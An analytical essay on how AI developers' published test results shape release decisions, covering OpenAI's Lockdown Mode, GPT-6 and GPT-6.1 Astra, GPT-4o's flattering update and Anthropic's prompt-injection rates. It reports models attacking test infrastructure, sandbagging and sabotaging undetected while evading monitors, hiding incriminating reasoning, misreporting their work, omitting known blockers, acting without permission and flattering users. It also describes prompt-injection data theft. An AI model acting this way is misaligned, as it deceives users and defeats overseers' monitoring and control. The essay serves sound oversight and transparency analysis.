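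Lockdown Mode switches off features that an attacker could use to get data out of a conversation, including agent mode, live connections to other services and file downloads. Users can still browse, but only copies of web pages that OpenAI has stored, so ChatGPT sends no live requests outside the company's network.

Lockdown Mode stops a common kind of data theft even when prompt injection works on the model. Suppose a hostile web page gets ChatGPT to send a user's private data to the attacker's website. The request would reach the attacker with normal browsing, but not in Lockdown Mode. The success rate for this route therefore doesn't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection, which makes Lockdown Mode a good answer to Willison's complaint that an attacker will find the 1% of attacks that a filter misses.

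Lockdown Mode does not stop attacks whose effects stay inside the conversation, so a hostile page could still make ChatGPT give the user a false summary. Administrators can also allow particular apps and actions in Lockdown Mode, and an app that can send messages might give an attacker another way to get data out. Users also lose many of the features that make an agent useful.

For everyone else, OpenAI attaches an "Elevated Risk" label to a short list of features in ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding tool Codex. For example, a developer who gives Codex access to the internet sees the label with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry's protections don't yet fully deal with these risks, and wants users to decide whether to accept them.

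A label can help a user choose between convenience and safety, but it doesn't show whether a feature fails against 0.1% of attacks or 10%. OpenAI will remove a label when it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated" the risk for general use. Like the wording in its Preparedness Framework, this leaves the standard to OpenAI's judgement.

Anthropic's published rates let outsiders criticise its decisions more precisely, as Willison did. But a rate doesn't protect anyone by itself, and Lockdown Mode gives a user with sensitive data a stronger guarantee against some kinds of data theft than a low measured attack success rate does.

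### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted who could use GPT-6 Astra's full abilities because a user who asks for help with hacking is a potential attacker. The company delayed the model in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards and voluntarily notified the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The first users were a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI initially reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to open them to more people doing defensive work through a part of the programme called Daybreak Blue.

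Limiting a release to a small group of vetted users can greatly reduce misuse. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a model's full hacking abilities to commit crimes. Releasing the model to ten million people would give those abilities to 1,000 criminals, while releasing it to 10,000 people would give them to one, even if the vetting were no better than choosing people at random. Effective vetting would reduce the number further.

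However, a criminal who passed the vetting or stole an approved user's account would have access to abilities that the ordinary version is meant to withhold. Vetted access also hinders honest security workers who haven't been approved, and they may need the model because criminals have similar tools. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

OpenAI also limits the ordinary version, making it refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts that look risky. Another system watches for actions that the user hasn't authorised. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a developer runs through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

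OpenAI needed this second kind of protection because Astra could also cause harm without a malicious user. To test for this, the company gave models very difficult hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the exercises. In tests that simulated the exercise's normal environment, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

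Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and Astra was better at keeping incriminating information out of it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI released the model anyway, pointing out that these results came mainly from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

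### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, less than four weeks after launching its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas and wasn't reliable enough to release. One was deception, because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would proceed with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026) also reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model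 was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

OpenAI has disclosed which tests went badly and in which direction, but it doesn't appear to have published the failure rates or the results it would have accepted, so it is unclear how strict its standard was. Stopping because the share of dishonest reports rose from 1% to 2% would be strict, whereas almost any company would have stopped if it rose from 1% to 20%.

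The nature of the failures may explain why OpenAI didn't release the model to fewer people or with more confirmations. Limiting a release works much better against misuse by outsiders than against a model that misleads its own users, because vetting keeps out attackers but these failures could happen with an honest user. Confirmations are less reliable when a model tends to proceed without asking, and a user who reads a false report of what the model did may not notice that anything went wrong. OpenAI could still have added controls outside the model, such as a separate system that blocks unauthorised actions.

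The decision didn't stop every 6.1 model. On 26 October, OpenAI published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum has sections on avoiding deception and respecting warnings.

The next Astra model followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section on "blocker deception". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays these findings and notes that both models had also become easier to jailbreak at first, which OpenAI partly solved by adjusting what they would refuse.

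Leaving out an obstacle is close to the kind of dishonesty that helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI can't be requiring each new model to do at least as well as the last one on every measure of honesty. The company may have had a good reason to treat the two models differently. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty may have been much more frequent or more serious, and the model also exceeded its instructions. Without the rates for both models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that its predecessor missed or OpenAI became more willing to accept this kind of dishonesty.

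### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI put another feature on hold for several reasons, only one of which was a measured failure rate. In October 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI paused the feature in March 2026 and set no release date.

OpenAI planned to use a system that estimates whether a user is an adult, but it classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). An AI wrote that article for a news site that has since closed, so the figure may be unreliable.

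The 12% is a false-negative rate, the share of minors misclassified as adults. It isn't an attack success rate, because a teenager can be misclassified without trying to fool the system. Teenagers who did try would probably be misclassified more often. If a million minors used ChatGPT, a 12% error rate would give 120,000 of them access to the feature, though not all would use it. OpenAI could have made the system stricter, but then it would have misclassified more adults as minors and made them prove their age.

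The same article describes other problems. OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the feature, partly because users might become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Engineers had struggled to stop the model from producing illegal sexual content. Families were suing the company over deaths they blamed on ChatGPT.

There were commercial reasons too. Particle.news' *OpenAI Shelves Erotic ChatGPT Mode Indefinitely*, a summary drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports objections from investors as well as staff. That same week, OpenAI moved to wind down its video generator, Sora, as it concentrated on fewer products. Sora didn't depend on telling adults from children in the same way, so OpenAI might have dropped the adult mode even if its age checks had worked much better. The 12% gave OpenAI a good safety reason to stop, but it may not have been why the company stopped.

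### GPT-4o's flattering update

Good test results can also lead a company to release something it should have held back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users excessively and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

OpenAI's review of the episode found that the update had done well in standard evaluations and that the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the measured results despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

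A larger sample would not have helped, because the tests measured the wrong things. The trial may even have made matters worse, since people often enjoy flattery and a model can score well by flattering them.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch. If it had no good measurement of a problem, it would rely on testers' impressions, even when other results looked favourable. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra more than a year later is consistent with that promise, although by then OpenAI had tests for the behaviour in question.

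The episode complicates the case for fixed failure-rate limits. A limit prevents senior staff from explaining away a bad result, but it does nothing about a problem nobody has measured. If a company treats passing its tests as enough for release, a tester with a vague but correct worry cannot stop the release.

### How far test results bind a company

The best evidence that a test result can stop a release would be a case where the company had every other reason to release the model. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. It was more capable than its predecessor, OpenAI had planned its debut for the following month, and the company was competing with Anthropic for customers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were preparing for expected stock market listings, which gave OpenAI another reason to show rapid progress.

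Even there, OpenAI had other reasons for caution. The cancellation came after a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving, and a serious incident just before a listing could have hurt the company far more than a delay. OpenAI also already had a new model on sale and could expect to replace the cancelled one soon. Giving up GPT-6.1 Astra was probably much less damaging than giving up GPT-6 Astra would have been a month earlier.

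Under similar pressures that August, OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns, while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it weakened that commitment in a revised policy in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on. The same argument about rivals can justify accepting a higher failure rate, and it becomes more persuasive to a company as the commercial cost of stopping rises.

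For most of these products, bad test results affected how and when the product was released more than whether it was released. Anthropic limited Claude for Chrome to 1,000 people when attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time, and waited three months before a larger release. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and restricted its hacking abilities. These limits and delays are evidence that the tests were more than a formality. But neither company had published a failure rate that would stop the release, so each could decide how much restriction was enough after seeing the results.

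The public cases may also be a misleading sample. Companies have little reason to announce that they abandoned a feature after a bad test, so test results may stop more releases than outsiders can see. They also have little reason to announce that they released a feature despite a bad result. Zeff described the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release over safety, but nobody outside the companies knows how many other models were nearly cancelled.

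## What developers publish about failure rates

Most of what outsiders know about release decisions comes from system cards, which developers write about their own models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, is a useful example because it reports many failures. It covers prompt injection on four surfaces. For three of them, it gives failure rates with and without safeguards, counted both by attempt and by scenario.

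### The Opus 4.8 card

With extended thinking on, attackers had these results on three of the surfaces:

| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Graphical interface | 14 | 200 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
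| Browser | 129 | 10 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |

On the fourth surface, tool use, an attacker with 100 attempts had a 9.6% chance of success, averaged over 19 scenarios. The card gives no figure for that test with safeguards on.

Value The Markets' *Understanding the Risks and Vulnerabilities of Claude Opus 4.8* warned cryptocurrency projects about the 31.5% rate, noting that a hijacked browser agent could drain their wallets. The article said that the rate was for the model without safeguards. For someone using Anthropic's own browser extension, 0.5% is more relevant, since the company turns its safeguards on by default in most of its agent products. A firm that builds its own trading agent on Opus 4.8 may not have the same protections, so its failure rate could be closer to 31.5%.

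The 31.5% was also an improvement on the previous model, Opus 4.7, against which attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time in the same test. The test favoured the newer model, though, because professional attackers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then replayed them on the other models. Anthropic warns in the card that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

Readers who saw only the failure rates without safeguards could have ranked Anthropic's models wrongly. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.8, failed in 5.9% of browser attempts without safeguards, far less often than Opus 4.8. With safeguards, it failed in 2.4% of attempts, about five times as often as Opus 4.8.

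The 0.5% is less precise than it looks. It covers only the attacks that the model encountered, and the card doesn't say how many there were, but readers can estimate how many succeeded. Attackers broke 3.9% of 129 scenarios, which is five, so at least five attacks worked. The model can't have encountered more than 1,290 attacks, so at most seven worked. The failures were spread over five scenarios, with no more than three in any one, so Anthropic couldn't have eliminated them by withholding a single kind of task. The 95% confidence interval for the share of scenarios that such attackers could break is about 1% to 9%.

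The card doesn't include that interval, or any other for prompt injection. It does give margins of error elsewhere. For example, Opus 4.8 gave harmless replies to 97.99% of risky requests about disordered eating, plus or minus 0.45 percentage points. The prompt injection tables only have a note that the best scores are highlighted without taking the margin of error into account.

Counts matter most in small tests, where one result can noticeably change a percentage. According to the table, adding safeguards to the graphical interface raised the share of broken scenarios from 50.0% to 57.1%, which is an increase from seven scenarios to eight out of 14. A footnote explains that attackers failed in all 200 attempts at the additional scenario without safeguards and succeeded once with them.

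### Checking a summary against its tables

Detailed tables also let readers check a company's summary of its own results. In the executive summary, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings, but that applying safeguards "closes the gap between the models in practice". That is true of the browser test, where Opus 4.8 with safeguards did better than its predecessor, but it isn't true of the other two surfaces in the table:

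| With safeguards and extended thinking | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, successful attempts | 0.43% | 2.09% |
| Coding, scenarios broken | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Graphical interface, successful attempts | 0.61% | 5.11% |
| Graphical interface, scenarios broken | 14.29% | 57.1% |
| Browser, successful attempts | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Browser, scenarios broken | 12.4% | 3.9% |

Attackers broke eight of 14 graphical-interface scenarios with Opus 4.8 and two with Opus 4.7. Customers whose agents use graphical interfaces therefore had a reason to stay with Opus 4.7, but they could not have learned this from the summary.

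Later in the card, Anthropic acknowledges "a slight regression" in coding and argues that Opus 4.8 strikes a better balance between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms on harmless content. That may well be right, but the card's prompt injection section gives no false-positive rates, so readers can't judge the trade-off.

The summary also mentions that Opus 4.8 got better at refusing malicious requests. This was true in Claude Code, where it refused 95.08% of them, up from 91.15% for Opus 4.7. But when the model could operate a computer, it refused 81.70% of harmful tasks, down from 89.29%. It failed to refuse in 41 of 224 attempts, compared with 24 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to Opus 4.8 being more willing to start a task without considering whether the user meant harm.

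Anthropic published every number needed to correct the summary, so none of this suggests that it was hiding anything. But few people read a document of more than 200 pages, and a company that published only the summary would have left its customers with a more favourable impression.

### Comparing cards

Results are harder to compare between cards than within one. In Anthropic's May card, Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of malicious requests in Claude Code and helped with 92.12% of legitimate ones. In the July card for Opus 5, Opus 4.8 refused 89.4% and helped with 99.8%. Changes that large are unlikely to be due to chance, so the test or its settings had probably changed. The May card warns that updates to the evaluations shift older models' results. Comparing a new model with older models retested in the same card is therefore more reliable.

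A company also chooses which results to feature most prominently. Anthropic reported in the executive summary of its June card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on the same model succeeded 29.7% of the time. Both results are accurate, but a reader would get a very different impression of the model from seeing only one of them.

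Developers can also report bad news in summaries. In its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

Publishing more numbers doesn't necessarily make the release decision clearer. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for Anthropic's November models. He agreed with the company that the new model hadn't reached the next threshold for biological risk, but he wanted to know what score would have reached it. He said the company gathers a lot of data, "and then we vibe", though he added that this usually leads to good decisions. The same complaint applies to the prompt injection results for Opus 4.8, because Anthropic never stated what browser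 failure rate would have been too high.

OpenAI disclosed in its card for GPT-5.6 that the UK AI Security Institute had got past the safeguards in every round of testing, which is arguably more candid than publishing any refusal rate. But it left out failure rates for the Atlas update and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro reported content safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like the 82% figure in OpenAI's GPT-4 card, these changes alone don't show how often the model still failed.

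### Releases without a card

Developers have released some models before publishing a model card, or without publishing one. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. xAI's successor company, SpaceXAI, reportedly launched Grok 4.5 without a card in 2026. Meta did not publish a card for its closed model either, according to Value The Markets.

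A card published after launch helps later customers, but people who sign up in the first weeks have to decide without it, and they are using the model when attackers first start to probe it. A company that writes its card after launch has also already made the release decision that the evidence was supposed to inform. It may have run all the tests beforehand, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

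For Grok 4.5, outsiders at least had FAR.AI's estimate that a reliable jailbreak would cost under $300. But that test covered only jailbreaks, so it did not measure how easily a web page could hijack an agent built on the model.

### Two proposed reporting templates

Even companies that publish cards leave out information readers need. Bandana Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviews nine public disclosures, dating from 2023 to May 2025, about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in the nine disclosures included exact numbers of both failures and trials. No result came with the information about related trials that readers would need to interpret it. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it predates the Opus 4.8 card.

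Her remedy is a form with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each kind of harm and each model before relying on a test without failures. The main ones fall into four groups:

- **What the testers did:** the kind of attack, the trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, and how many responses they sampled for each prompt.
- **How precise the result is:** an upper bound on the failure rate, an estimate of how strongly related trials resemble one another, and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.
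- **How much the result should change a belief:** how often the same attack breaks a model known to be unsafe, how often it breaks an acceptable one, and the standard of proof the company chose.
- **How far the result extends:** how closely the test resembles real use, and how the model copes with reworded prompts and unfamiliar kinds of attack.

The developer would also enter the strongest claim the test supports. If it suspects a danger is too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur wants it to say so and list the other evidence it relies on.

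The published details of the Opus 4.8 browser test would fill in a fair part of the form. They cover who the attackers were, the number of scenarios and attempts, and how the testers checked for success. The results for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, serve as a rough positive control. With safeguards on, the same attacks succeeded against that model in 46.5% of scenarios, so attacks too weak to get past safeguards can't explain the low rate for Opus 4.8. The missing entries include the number of attacks encountered, the confidence bounds and the standard of proof.

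Kaur writes that developers already hold all the data the form requires. They do have the counts, which they could publish with almost no effort. But it is doubtful that they have the rate at which an attack breaks acceptable models, since they would first need a model that everyone agreed was acceptable. Kaur lists the difficulty of estimating this rate as a limitation and suggests using an upper bound instead.

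Palia and colleagues at Microsoft propose a record that links one version of a product and one claim about it to one decision. The record has 13 parts, including the product's permissions and safeguards, who might be harmed, how the testers confirmed what happened, and who accepted the remaining uncertainty. Reviewers classify the evidence as supporting the claim, partially supporting it, not supporting it, contradicting it or leaving it undecided. The record must end with a short statement of what the evidence does and doesn't establish, and what should happen as a result.

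For Opus 4.8 in the browser, such a statement might be that the test partially supports the claim that professional attackers rarely succeed within ten attempts when safeguards are on. The test doesn't show how well the model would withstand attacks developed specifically against it. Anthropic would then have to name the decision that depends on the claim, perhaps making the model the default in its browser extension, and list the events that would make it reconsider. The card's prompt injection section doesn't connect any rate to a decision in this way.

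A company could complete Kaur's form perfectly without giving any reason for releasing the product, or complete the Microsoft record with a sensible argument based on only 14 scenarios. The Microsoft record calls for numerators, denominators and justified intervals, so a company that filled it in thoroughly would supply much of what Kaur wants. Its weakness is that much of it is prose. Palia and colleagues warn that it could become "compliance theater" if companies earn credit for completing it rather than for reasoning well. They want each important claim to link to something a reviewer can inspect, and they accept "not assessed" and "withheld" as answers.

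### Legal requirements

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers to publish an attack success rate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest in the United States to requiring developers to publish failure rates. Since January 2026, developers of the models trained with the most computing power have had to publish a transparency report when they release a new one. The basic report covers matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

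"Results" could include failure rates, but the law doesn't prescribe any measure. A company could presumably comply by reporting that it had tested its safeguards and judged the risk low. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A browser agent that lets criminals empty one bank account at a time falls well short of that threshold. Companies may put the required information in a system card or publish it separately, so a missing card doesn't prove a company broke the law.

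New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe harm. There is no federal equivalent.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to report more detail but publish less of it. A company that follows the code's safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a model report with its evaluation results, a description of its safeguards and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. If attack success rates formed part of that reasoning, the office should see them. The company has to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can demonstrate their compliance in another way.

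The code focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, as companies' own release thresholds do. A law requiring developers to report attack success rates for browser and email agents would be easier to write, because many companies already run these tests.

### Arguments for and against publishing

Published rates help buyers who can act on them. A business that read the Opus 4.8 card could see that safeguards worked much better in the browser than on the graphical interface, and could limit its agents to the browser. Publishing rates also gives developers an incentive to improve. When The Decoder suggested in July that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in the browser, Anthropic benefited from having published much worse results two months earlier, because outsiders would otherwise have had no measure of the improvement.

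Publishing failure rates helps attackers, but probably only a little. A patient criminal could learn from the Opus 4.8 table to attack the graphical interface, where 200 attempts broke more than half of the scenarios even with safeguards on. But the table doesn't show which scenarios failed or what text the attackers used, and criminals with a subscription can find weak surfaces themselves. Palia and colleagues suggest publishing methods, versions, exclusions and uncertainty, while letting authorised reviewers inspect the sensitive material. A company that withholds something would have to explain why.

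A more serious worry is that developers suffer for being candid. Journalists can write about a 31.5% failure rate only if a company measures and publishes it. In a one-week contest that Anthropic hosted with Gray Swan, Opus 4.8 on its own resisted attacks better than comparable models from other companies. If that result is reliable, customers frightened off by the 31.5% may have moved to a less safe model. A developer that expects this reaction will be tempted to publish less or choose easier tests.

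The press doesn't always react that way. In February, VentureBeat described prompt injection as a risk that nobody had quantified for years, and treated Anthropic's rates for Opus 4.6 as information that security teams could use, although some were far worse than 31.5%. Developers would also be penalised less for candour if all of them had to publish the same kind of figure, because none could stay silent. This is the best argument for a legal duty to publish. The law would need to specify the test, or companies would compete by testing against the weakest attacker.

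Disclosure can also shift responsibility to people who can't act on it. Anthropic warned users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. VentureBeat reported Simon Willison's objection that it was unfair to ask this of users who aren't programmers. He has a good point, since a hidden instruction works because the user doesn't see it. By the time an agent does something visibly odd, it may already have sent a file to the attacker.

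A percentage would not help those users much either. Someone who learns that 0.5% of attacks succeed still doesn't know how many attacks to expect or whether today's task is risky, and a warning that users can't act on mainly protects the company. They can follow concrete advice, such as keeping the agent logged out of their bank, but a protective default would be more reliable. Publishing rates is worthwhile for security teams, who can block websites, remove permissions and compare suppliers, but it doesn't excuse a company from protecting everyone else.

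### Independent measurement and who pays for it

Anthropic ran most of the Opus 4.8 evaluations itself, but it relied heavily on Gray Swan for the prompt injection tests. Gray Swan tested the model on its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which it developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan also supplied the automated attacker for the coding and graphical interface tests and helped host the contest. Only the browser test was Anthropic's own, and outside professionals found the attacks for it.

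Anthropic calls Gray Swan an external research partner. In its account of the tests, Anthropic doesn't state what it paid or who funded the contest's prizes. A company that sells testing to AI developers has an interest in keeping them as customers, as credit-rating agencies do when bond issuers pay for the ratings. It also has an interest in finding flaws, because developers would have little reason to hire a tester that never found any.

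The Opus 4.8 results suggest that the second interest was strong enough here. Gray Swan's standard attacker had found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models in coding. Anthropic could have published that favorable result, but it worked with Gray Swan to train a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 57.5% of the coding scenarios when the model had no safeguards.

The contest also had some protection against bias. Gray Swan hid the models' identities from the attackers, so they couldn't go easy on one company or concentrate on another. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario on each model, so a single productive attacker couldn't add many successes to the same scenario and model. But the contest had only 12 scenarios, and Anthropic tested its own models without product safeguards, while other companies' models may have had some.

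Who controls publication of a test's results matters more than who pays for the test. A developer that commissions a test can usually decide whether to publish the results, so outsiders see only those it chooses to release. FAR.AI published its comparison of four companies' models itself, so no single developer could pick out the favourable parts. Government funding frees the UK AI Security Institute from commercial pressure, but the institute still depends on developers for access to models before release.

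Kaur wants independent bodies to hold the test prompts and independent evaluators to judge whether a test can support the claim a company bases on it. Such an evaluator could have told Anthropic that 14 graphical interface scenarios were too few to show that safeguards had closed the gap with Opus 4.7.

Anthropic has tried a kind of review that takes less effort. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card's section on alignment, along with access to many of the company's internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. The model found no false statements and no sign of omissions in bad faith, but recommended several changes, including a clearer admission that there had been no specific test for a model gaming its own training. Anthropic published the review and broadly agreed with it.

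This check has an advantage because few outside reviewers would get to read a company's internal messages. But a company's own model reviewing its report is far from independent scrutiny. The model may miss the same problems as the people who trained it, and Anthropic had to tell it not to rely on earlier reviews because it had previously found the review for Opus 4.7 and produced something very similar. The review also covered only the alignment section, so it could not have caught the overstatement about prompt injection.
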